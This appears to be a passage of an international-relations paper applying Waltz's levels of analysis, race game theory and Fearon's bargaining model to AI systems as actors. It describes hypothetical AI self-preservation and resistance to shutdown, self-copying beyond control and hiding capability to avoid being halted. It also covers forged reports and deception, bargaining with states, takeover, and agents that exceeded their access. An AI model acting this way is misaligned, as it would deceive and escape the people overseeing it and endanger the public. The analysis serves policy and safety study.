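The differences between human and AI agents have the least effect on the conditions that concern the ruler. A government may have or lack other forces, other suppliers and staff who can still do the work, whether its agent is a captain or a computer program. Russia had an army besides Wagner in 2023, while Milan had nobody who could beat Sforza in 1448.

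## Where AI fits among Waltz's three levels of analysis

When Sforza turned on Milan in 1448, his ambition, the republic's weak institutions and the lack of any authority above the Italian states all played a part. Writers on war have long disagreed about which kind of cause matters most. Kenneth Waltz noticed this disagreement among the authors he was reading in 1951, while cramming for an oral exam at Columbia University.

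### Immediate and permissive causes

*Man, the State and War* (Waltz, 1959) distinguishes three levels at which people have explained war. St Augustine and Spinoza, among others, blamed human nature. Many liberals and socialists blamed how states are organized internally, and expected peace once every state was democratic or socialist. Rousseau blamed anarchy, under which each state has to protect itself and none can be sure what the others will do.

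Waltz first called these levels of analysis, then changed the word to "images". In a 2001 preface, he explained that people who think in levels easily come to believe they can pick whichever one they like. He thought the three belonged together, with anarchy as the framework for the other two.

Waltz gives the example of a bank robbery. A man robs a bank because he wants money, is fairly bold and has little respect for the law. Weak policing doesn't give anyone these traits, but more of the people who have them will rob banks where policing is weak. Similarly, the immediate causes of every war are the acts of particular people or states. Anarchy is a permissive cause, since nothing above the states prevents them from fighting. It explains why wars keep happening, but not why any particular war happened.

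The two kinds of cause can be hard to separate. A state may attack its neighbour now because it fears the neighbour will be too strong in ten years. That fear is the immediate cause of the war, but the state has reason to be afraid only because nobody would protect it later.

Waltz concluded that removing a single cause of war may not prevent war, because the other causes may be enough to produce it. The attempt may even make war more likely. In the 1930s, for example, Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace.

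An essay in E-International Relations argues that Waltz examined anarchy less critically than the other two explanations because he wanted to promote it. The criticism has some merit, since anarchy is also present in peacetime and so cannot explain why peace breaks down when it does. But Waltz admitted this, and the distinction between immediate and permissive causes is useful even to someone who thinks he overrated anarchy.

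In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz defined the structure of a political system more exactly, by three features. The first is its ordering principle, either anarchy or a hierarchy in which some parties have authority over others. The second is the functions of its units. Waltz thought analysts could ignore this feature under anarchy because states all do much the same things, since each has to raise taxes, keep order and defend itself. The third is the distribution of capabilities, which mostly means the number of great powers.

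AI could enter this scheme in several places, and a hypothetical crisis helps to compare them. Two nuclear-armed states are quarrelling over an island. One of them uses an AI system to run its early-warning network, which combines satellite images, radar and intercepted messages. One night the rival, fearing an attack, moves its missiles out of their bases. The system wrongly reports that the rival is about to launch them, and urges its own state's president to destroy them within 20 minutes. The president agrees, and a war begins.

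### A decision-maker with its own dispositions

The system may have urged a strike because of its own dispositions. Perhaps training left it with a strong tendency to read ambiguous movements as preparations for an attack, or with an unintended goal that a war would serve. The immediate cause of the war would then be a decision-maker's character, as pessimists about human nature argue, except that this decision-maker isn't human. Arsenault points out that non-human agency would be awkward for classical realists, who trace conflict to human nature, as well as for Waltz's followers.

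A different decision-maker might have prevented this war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. A more credulous officer might have told his superiors that the attack was real.

Waltz had a good objection to blaming war on human nature. Human nature was the same in 1910 as in 1914, so it cannot explain why there was peace in one year and war in the other. The objection is weaker for AI systems because their dispositions change from one version to the next. If last year's version would have advised the president to wait, the new version's dispositions explain why there was a war this year. Engineers could test this by running both versions on the data recorded on the night of the decision, which historians cannot do with the Kaiser. The test is imperfect because,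 as Rendall and colleagues note, leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

Retraining the system would not remove the danger that comes from anarchy. The rival would still fear an attack and have reasons to move its missiles in a crisis. The rival might even become bolder if it learned that the new version always advised waiting.

### Part of the state's machinery

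In another version of the crisis, the system has no unusual dispositions of its own. The air force decided that a missed attack was far worse than a false alarm and had the system trained accordingly. It also abolished a second, independent check to save time. The system's advice was what one would expect from these decisions. In this case, the system belongs to the internal make-up of the state, along with the constitution and the army.

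Replacing the system would achieve little here, because the air force would have the next one trained the same way. The war might not have happened if the government had kept the independent check, given the president more time, or treated false alarms as serious failures.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect arrangements of this kind. Weaker states that are losing ground may be tempted to automate nuclear decisions. States and designers pass their biases on to the systems they build. Officials who don't recognise a system's limits may rely on it too much in a crisis, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it. Several nations have pledged that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but a president's approval could become a formality, like that of an air-defence officer who has two seconds to decide on each shot.

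*Algorithmic Diplomacy and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes regarding AI systems as agents if their training data and objectives create tendencies that partly escape the intentions of the people who deploy them. Even the warning system could pass this test if nobody at the air force had realised how many false alarms to expect. But many ministries have habits that their ministers never intended, and we still count those ministries as parts of the state. Unintended tendencies are therefore not enough to place an AI system outside the state's internal make-up.

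### A new kind of unit under anarchy

Now suppose the system has copied itself to servers in several countries and no government can switch it off. It still provides the state with early warning in exchange for electricity and hardware. It correctly concludes that the rival is only moving its missiles, but it urges a strike anyway because the rival is preparing a cyber operation to delete it and a war would disrupt the preparations.

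The president is now like a leader who receives intelligence from an ally with its own quarrel. She might have avoided the war by asking what the AI system stood to gain from it. The rival might have avoided it by dropping the cyber operation or hiding it better. Changing the AI system's goals would also have prevented this war, but it would not stop another party from trying to draw an ally into one.

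It is less clear whether such a system would be part of the structure that Waltz described in 1979. He accepted that firms and other bodies act in world politics, but he defined structure by the major units only. A system that can mislead one president is an actor, but it does not change the structure. If its capabilities matched those of the two leading states, the world would have three great powers instead of two, and Waltz thought that the number mattered a great deal.

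An independent AI system would also have different functions from a state. It would have no population to tax or police, and it would buy electricity from states instead of producing its own. Waltz expected such specialisation in hierarchies, where one party can safely depend on another, but not under anarchy. The political scientist John Ruggie objected in 1983 that medieval Europe had no common ruler but contained popes, emperors, cities and lords with quite different functions. If he was right, anarchy does not force units to be alike, and independent AI systems would be a second reason to restore the differences in function that Waltz left out of his account.

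### An AI system that rules

Rendall and colleagues suggest a more drastic change, in which a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could replace anarchy with hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might become the ruler itself. They think any analysis of an AI race that leaves this out is "drastically incomplete".

In this version of the crisis, one AI system controls the warning networks, communications and missiles of both states. It still asks the president to approve the strike, but it could launch without her. It chose to target the rival's bases because officers there tried to take back their launch codes. The island no longer matters, and the conflict is closer to a ruler putting down a revolt than to a war between states as Waltz understood it.

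Waltz thought that world government was the logical remedy for anarchy but unattainable in practice. He warned that people might die in the attempt to unite, or unite and live "a life worse than death". States have never agreed to give up their independence, but an AI system with enough power would not need them to agree. In that sense it could bring about Waltz's remedy, and his warning about life afterwards would still apply.

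Waltz also observed that the force needed to hold a society together grows with the differences among its members. A ruler that shared few aims with its subjects would presumably need a great deal of force, and there could be civil wars where its control was patchy. To prevent the strike on the missile bases, people would have had to limit the system's powers while they still could. Limiting a ruler's powers is a familiar problem of government, and Waltz's account of anarchy doesn't help much with it.

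For Waltz, hierarchy means that some parties have the right to command and others the duty to obey, so an AI system that destroyed people, or took their resources while ignoring them, would not be ruling them. Several independent AI systems that could not subdue one another would be in anarchy, as states are. It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI could ever be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces, and others who expect spies would soon erase any lead. The placement is coherent, but it requires much more to go wrong than the other three do.

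### Survival as a premise and as a means

Waltz's 1979 theory, usually called neorealism, rests on the premise that states seek at least to survive. He defended this premise as a simplification, reasoning that a state can rarely get anything else it wants once it has ceased to exist. In 1959 he had remarked that a state that wanted peace above everything could have it at any time by surrendering, which few states do.

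Rendall and colleagues note that this resembles the case for expecting advanced AI to pursue power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made that case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it into the idea of instrumental convergence that Goldstein relies on. Bostrom expected that, with almost any goal, a capable AI system would have reasons to acquire resources, keep running, keep its present goal and improve its abilities.

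In a simple example, a system can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps three other outcomes within reach. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the system does better by staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on keeps 99 outcomes within reach, that rises to 99 cases out of 100.

Neorealists treat survival as an end in itself for states, which have no final task to complete. For the AI system, survival is only a means to its goal. A system whose goal is to finish a bridge has no reason to keep running once the bridge is done, and it loses nothing by shutting down halfway through if a successor with the same goal takes over.

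Neorealists derive a state's need for power from its surroundings. A state arms because nobody else will protect it. Writers on instrumental convergence usually start from the agent's goal, but what an AI system gains by seizing power also depends on its surroundings. A system that can rely on its operators to let it finish its work has little to gain, and it would risk provoking them. Neorealists disagree about how much power it makes sense to seek. Waltz thought that states usually want enough to be secure, because others combine against a state that grows too strong. John Mearsheimer thinks that they want as much as they can get. Anyone who accepts instrumental convergence still has to work out how much power it makes sense for an AI system to seek.

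Critics of the neorealist premise that states seek to survive point to exceptions. East Germany dissolved itself in 1990 to join West Germany, Czechoslovakia split in two at the end of 1992, and Nazi Germany risked its survival for conquest. Wendt objects that "anarchy is what states make of it", so states that have learned to trust one another need not behave as Waltz expects. Waltz could answer that his theory allows for exceptions, as long as most states want to survive and those that neglect their security tend to suffer for it.

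Critics of instrumental convergence have a stronger case, because there is less behaviour that counts against their doubts. The count above treats every goal as equally likely, but developers try to train systems that do a job and let people switch them off. If they succeeded in giving a system the goal of doing whatever its operators currently want, that goal would give it a reason to accept being switched off.

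In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument. Even for goals chosen at random, he found only some of the tendencies Bostrom predicted, mainly protecting one's present goals and preferring options that leave more choices open later. He thought this gave at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

Those who defend the idea can reply with Goldstein's points about long-term goals and flawed training. A few power-seeking systems would also be enough to do harm. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought that neither people who see a large existential risk from power-seeking AI nor people who see no such risk could easily justify being almost certain. Later evidence is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected far more access than their tasks required, but mostly accepted that their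 runs would end. It seems reasonable to expect some AI systems to seek power, but premature to assume that all of them do, the way neorealists assume that states want to survive.

### Whether competition would favour AI systems that seek power

Waltz's theory does not require every government to think as it describes, because he believed that competition would partly push states toward the behavior it predicts. States that protect themselves badly lose territory or disappear, and others copy the ones that do well. For example, many armies imitated the Prussian general staff after Prussia defeated France in 1871. The argument is weaker because few states disappear, so competition between them depends mostly on imitation.

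Developers replace AI models within months, so selection among them could be much faster than selection among states. But for now people do the selecting. Developers keep the systems that buyers like, and would probably withdraw one that they caught taking computing power for itself. This works against open power-seeking, but less well against systems that hide it, since people cannot reject a system for behavior they haven't noticed.

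Rivalry between states could change what buyers of AI systems want. Rendall and colleagues expect that states seeking influence will commission the most powerful systems, and that states that put less weight on power will lose ground to those that put more. This selection does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own, and it could end in catastrophe even if every system did exactly what its state wanted.

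Something closer to Waltz's mechanism would start once AI systems could earn money and run on computers that they controlled. If five of 100 such systems spent their income on making copies and so doubled in number every year, while the other 95 did not, after five years there would be 160 copying systems and still 95 others, although no system had changed its goals. If governments shut down half of the copying systems each year, there would still be only five at the end of each year. Governments have rarely had such control over one another, and their control over AI systems depends on whether they can find the copies.

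### Whether AI needs a level of its own

The best argument for a fourth level is that an AI model need not stay inside one state, whereas Waltz's levels are nested, with people living in states and states making up the international system. In the island crisis, both governments might have bought warning systems that used the same model from the same company. If the model tended to misclassify precautions as preparations to attack, it would do so in both capitals on the same night. Each government would then start to prepare a strike, and the other side's system would detect this and treat it as confirmation of an attack. Neither the states' institutions nor anarchy would explain why both systems made the same mistake at once.

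But causes that cross borders are not new. Socialists in many countries shared a doctrine before 1914, and Waltz discussed them under the internal make-up of states. An AI model used in two states is likewise a cause inside each of them. If it leads both states into error at the same time, their common supplier explains the coincidence. An analyst has to take the supplier into account, but doesn't need a new level of analysis to do so.

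A separate level for AI would also hide the differences between the versions of the crisis. Retraining the system would have prevented the war in one version and done almost nothing in another. An investigator who classified the war under "AI" would still have to find out whether the advice came from the system's dispositions, the air force's orders or a purpose the system pursued for itself.

Waltz's three levels are worth keeping, with changes to what belongs in them. The individual level has to include nonhuman decision-makers, whose dispositions engineers can alter and which may advise both sides at once. The international level has to allow for units that are not states but depend on states for some of what they need. Waltz could treat hierarchy among states as a mere logical possibility because he could not see who would impose it, but that is harder to do if an AI system might impose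 it.

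## Rivalry between states when AI is a third party

In the island crisis, both governments already had powerful AI systems when the quarrel began. An AI race starts earlier, when each government decides whether to build such systems quickly or hold back. Analysts usually treat the race as a contest between two states, but their conclusions change if an AI system could take the prize from both.

### Two states and no AI party

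Suppose two rival states are competing over influence worth 100 points. If both hold back, they get 50 each. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 90 and its rival 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and the effort leaves each with 45.

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a state that holds back, it brings 90 instead of 50, and against a state that races, 45 instead of 10. Both states therefore race, although both would be better off holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026), an article on AI governance, discusses AI arms races and lax safety rules in these terms. It cites an American commission that thought the United States could not give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

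Some models of a race also include the risk of a disaster. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, developers decide at each step whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. The chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

### A chance that AI takes control

Now suppose that racing carries a chance q that an AI system takes control, which leaves both states with nothing. A state that races alone can then expect 90(1 − q). Holding back is at least as good if

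90(1 − q) ≤ 50, or q ≥ 4/9.

Once q reaches 4/9, about 44%, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the state still does best to race, because 45(1 − q) is more than 10(1 − q) for any q below 1. The rival has already exposed both states to the danger, so holding back would only mean losing the race as well.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and otherwise it races. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that is confident its rival will hold back races anyway, to take advantage of that restraint.

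A threshold of 44% is very high, but it depends on how much a state values winning. If the state valued a lone victory at 60 instead of 90, it would hold back once the risk exceeded about 17%, and at 55 the threshold would fall to about 9%. A government that wants security and cares little about dominance would therefore prefer restraint at a much lower perceived risk from AI.

A second racer may also raise q, since two hurried projects give AI systems two chances to escape. The table compares the original game with two versions in which the risk from a single racer is 50%. In the last column, each racer adds an independent risk, so people have a 25% chance of staying in control if both race.

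| | No AI risk | 50% risk, however many race | 50% risk from each racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | 90 for the racer, 10 for its rival | 45 and 5 | 45 and 5 |
| Both race | 45 each | 22.5 each | 11.25 each |

The extra risk makes a race worse, but it also makes restraint easier to achieve. In the middle column, a state should hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will, while in the last column 56% is enough. If the risk from each racer rose above 7/9 (78%), a state should hold back even if its rival raced, because its own project would add more danger than advantage.

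This depends on what governments believe about the risk. Suppose one government puts q at 10% and the other at 60%. The first expects 81 points from racing alone, so it races whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it races too, even though it would otherwise have avoided a race.

The game also complicates a popular proposal, supported by Rendall and colleagues, that states share solutions to the problem of aligning AI with people's aims, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Suppose sharing cut the risk from each racer from 50% to 30%. If both states were racing anyway, each could expect about 22 points instead of 11. But if they had been holding back out of fear of AI, a lone racer could now expect 63, more than the 50 from holding back. Both might then race and end up with 22 each. Sharing safety research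 is still sensible between states that are already racing, and Rendall and colleagues think it would signal a wish to cooperate, which the game leaves out. It is less clearly good where fear of AI is the main thing stopping states from racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that a race would be a trust dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, claiming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that a longer lead would leave the United States more room for safety. Katzke and Futerman grant the military advantage for the sake of argument, assume that governments understand what is at stake and care most about survival, and ask what a race would be like under these assumptions.

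War would be the earliest danger. An AI system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten the rival's existence, so the rival would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished, and might expect to keep the attack limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to military action.

They consider three ways a state might race without much risk of war. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no competitor to race against. The state might hide its project, which would be hard because data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are visible. Or its rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Protecting the research from spies would also give the rival more reason to attack,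 while failing to protect it would let the rival keep up.

If the project survived, its owner could lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They argue that it becomes more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because a state can pull that far ahead only if its systems improve very quickly, and methods of control would have to keep pace. In the game above, this means that q and the lone racer's 90 points are not independent, because whatever raises that payoff also makes control harder to keep.

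The last danger they describe is the concentration of power in the winning country. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American superintelligence meant to protect democracy might therefore destroy it, even if the system remained under human control.

The case that these dangers exist is stronger than the case that they make cooperation likely. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust dilemma, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 2 and its rival nothing. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. This helps explain why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

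Another of their examples points the other way. The United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, so it races, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back. The example leaves out the dangers of war and domestic tyranny, and adding them could reverse the result. How much trust a state needs depends on the size of those dangers, which are very large by assumption in the earlier illustration.

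Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. Arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to check compliance may also see enough to plan an attack. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an easier case, since it would need enormous, visible data centres and nobody's economy would depend on it yet. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed fewer computers. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

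### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race under three headings: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and AI may escape human control. Katzke and Futerman also list the last two, but in place of the first they warn of tyranny at home. Rendall and colleagues also mention that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

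They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. That could change if a rival's systems were plainly improving themselves very quickly, or if a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, coincided with a race. Disbelief in superintelligence protects against war, but it also keeps governments from preparing to control one.

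Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is yet a race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of a Chinese race as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The evidence is mostly about public behaviour, so it cannot rule out a secret project. But in a trust dilemma, what each state believes about the other matters as much as what the other is doing. If Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing is racing, it has a reason to race, and then Beijing does too.

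### An AI party that takes sides

These games use q to model the AI system as a hazard. If the system is instead a strategic actor, it can try to change the two states' choices.

In a trust dilemma, an AI system could influence whether states race by changing what they believe about each other. In the version where each racer adds a 50% risk, a state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint should hold back. If a forged report lowered that confidence to 50%, the state should race. An AI system that would gain from a race, or that expected inspectors to shut it down, would therefore have a reason to spread suspicion. The same forgery would be pointless in the original prisoner's dilemma, because both states race whatever they believe. Governments may also use AI systems to check one another's compliance, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, and an AI inspector with a stake in the result could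 mislead both sides. An AI system that preferred stability could instead give both sides honest information.

It could also bargain with one state against another. Suppose that the stronger state has 45 units of power, the weaker state 35 and the AI system 20. Together, the weaker state and the AI system have 55, enough to outweigh the stronger state. The stronger state then has reason to make an offer of its own, so a party with less than half its power may decide the outcome. If the AI system had only 5 units, it could not tip the balance and neither state would need to offer it much. (Power does not really add up so neatly, since allies quarrel and duplicate one another's work.)

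States that are losing would have the most reason to accept an AI system's help. Suppose a state expects 10 points if it loses the race, and an AI system offers it an outcome worth 60. If the AI system breaks its promise, the state gets nothing. The offer is worth accepting if the chance that the AI system will keep its word is better than one in six. A state that could count on 50 points would need a chance better than five in six. Both states face a commitment problem, because they could do little about a broken promise once the AI system had what it wanted, but the losing state would lose less if the AI system broke its promise.

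Rendall and colleagues quote a similar scenario from Lukas Gloor, who wrote in 2016 that a superintelligence could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments. He thought it would choose governments "who have little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. Francesco Sforza, a human agent, did something comparable when he made a deal with Venice before turning on Milan. The AI agents of 2026 did nothing of this kind, and an AI system could probably make such an offer credible only once it was beyond its developer's reach. A government might not know whom it was dealing with. The agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code used several false names.

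Rival states might also join forces against an AI system, as Britain and the United States did with the Soviet Union against Germany. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes something close to an alliance before such a system exists, in which states would halt dangerous advances in AI but keep access to current, safe applications. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, explains why China might be interested. An American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance.

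This reasoning gives China a motive to oppose an American project whether or not the Americans can control the AI it produces. China would join an alliance against AI more readily if the project stopped than if the Americans promised to be careful. Once an AI system had escaped, each state would, as in other alliances, like the other to bear the burden of the fight, and each might suspect the other of hoping to capture the system for itself. The AI system could exploit this by offering one of them a separate peace. The state that had lost control might also hide the escape while there was still time to act together, out of embarrassment or for fear of an attack on its data centres.

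### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a superintelligence strategy based partly on deterrence. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotage is fairly easy and that MAIM already describes the major powers' situation. Their strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups and to strengthen a state's own economy and armed forces.

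Rendall and colleagues report a fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. In the race game, officials who valued a lone victory at 90 would accept any such risk below 44%.

The threat of sabotage and the risk of losing control of AI reinforce each other in discouraging a state from racing alone. Suppose a state ends up with 40 points if its rival sabotages its project. Without any risk from AI, sabotage would have to succeed at least 80% of the time to make racing alone unattractive. If a project that escaped sabotage carried a 20% chance of losing control, that threshold would fall to about 69%.

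*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives this approach qualified support. Deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up, and it would be especially useful if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. But they think it could delay progress but not stop it for good, and might lead to military escalation. They worry in particular about projects that become very hard to sabotage with cyberattacks. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a state might have to choose quickly between launching them and accepting defeat.

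*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war at all, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. The proposal fits a trust dilemma well, since a state that would hold back if it felt safe needs reassurance more than threats. It would fit less well if winning still looked worth the risk, because reassurance does not help against a rival that would race even if it were sure the other would hold back.

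An AI party also complicates deterrence by sabotage, which works because a government wants to avoid sabotage and can stop the project. If the project's AI system learned that a foreign power might bomb its data centre, it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere before its government gave in. It might also pass on news of a planned attack, or damage the rival's project in a way that looked like its own government's work. The rival would then retaliate against people who had kept to the bargain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, want rivals to intervene before a project reaches superintelligence, while its systems would have less power to do any of this.

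### How officials and their advisers describe the threat

Advisers to governments increasingly mention AI systems that act for themselves, but usually as one item on a list. Mitre listed five problems for the Senate: "wonder weapons", shifts of power between states, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. He also warned that progress on one may undermine progress on another. In the race game, for example, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first may create both the instability and the independent AI system that it fears.

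*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, lists loss of control to a rogue superintelligence separately from war between AI superpowers. Such lists are useful as reminders, but they don't cover cases where a war is already under way when control fails, or where the rogue system has taken a side in it.

Other accounts do not treat AI as a party. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. It groups the effects of AI by how they change a state's power to deter and use force, its resources, and its ability to understand its surroundings. In this scheme AI can strengthen or weaken a state, but it is not an actor that states must negotiate with.

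### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council described the same arrangements but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks cover only systems far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had accepted the term.

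Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The misunderstanding he had in mind was between governments, but people need to insist on human command only if an AI system might otherwise make the decision.

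Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more general remarks by Xi about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. It also says that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

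The new understanding covers many more operations than the 2024 one, on Bessent's account, but it is vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not yet settled which actions count as major or how much a person must do. The two countries also continue to compete. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful" (speech printed in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Washington also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

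Military contacts have grown alongside the AI talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year.

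The incident channel could matter most in a case like the cyber race, where one state's AI system breaks into a company in the other state without orders. The first government could call to say that it had not authorised the attack, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. The other side would therefore want evidence such as the system's records, which might also reveal what the system can do and which networks it has already entered.

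## Bargaining and war between people and AI systems

An incident channel may help two governments talk about an AI system that is out of control, but it does not help them reach a settlement with the system. If the system were a strategic actor with something like the power of a state, they might have to bargain with it or fight it. Goldstein applies political scientists' standard model of that choice, which they built for states, to a possible war between people and AI systems.

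### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so whatever the outcome, they would have done better to agree on it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements when the leaders on both sides are rational.

Suppose people and an AI system are disputing 100 units of electricity and computing power. In a war, the AI system would have a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 40 − 10 = 30 units to the AI system and 60 − 10 = 50 to people. Any division that gives the AI system more than 30 but less than 50 units is better than war for both.

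A stronger AI system would get more, but there would still be a deal to make. If its chance of winning were 80%, both sides would prefer any AI share between 70 and 90 to a war. In general, if the AI system's chance is p and war costs it a and people h, the range runs from

100p − a to 100p + h,

so it is always as wide as the two costs together. Conflicting goals and a powerful AI system are therefore not enough to explain a war. Fearon argued that anarchy is not enough either, because it does not explain why states would choose something that costs both of them.

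Fearon's result assumes that each side has a true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide whatever is in dispute. The last assumption may fail for some AI systems. Suppose the system needs 60 units for a single project, so a share between 30 and 50 would be of no use to it. The parties could instead draw lots, with a 40% chance that the AI system gets all 100. Each side would have the same odds as in a war, without the damage. Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery. But the loser of the draw could still start a war. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which a deal exists but one side cannot be sure that the other will keep it.

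### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI system believes its chance of winning is 70%, while people still put it at 40%. The AI system expects 60 from a war and demands at least that much. People expect 50 and will give up no more than 50. No division satisfies both sides, so they fight.

Fearon held that rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. A disagreement that leads to war therefore requires private information and a reason not to share it. For example, the AI system may have a secret way into the army's communications. If it only claims this, people have reason to doubt it, because a weaker system would say the same thing to get better terms. If it proves the claim, the army will block its access and the system's chance of winning will fall.

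Goldstein expects people to find an AI system's strength unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely a system is to win a war. No one has fought a war against AI systems, and such a war might be over control of the internet instead of land. Biological weapons may do nothing to software. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and researchers understand little about how they make decisions.

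These reasons make a war hard to predict for everyone, but two equally ignorant parties might still agree on the odds. Goldstein acknowledges this and adds that people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile. People certain of victory would expect 90 from a war and offer at most 10, but the AI system would want at least 30. By Fearon's strict standard, this is a failure of reasoning and so falls outside his theory of rational war, but that doesn't make it less likely.

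Unlike most negotiating parties, an AI system that people can still switch off may gain by seeming weak. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt any AI system that they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common, and they expect to lose less by hiding their ability than they would gain by continuing, then all of them hide it, whatever their goals. Even a system that cared about people would do so if it valued continuing, so concealment would not be evidence of hostility. People would then underestimate the system's strength in any later dispute, which could produce the 70% and 40% in the example.

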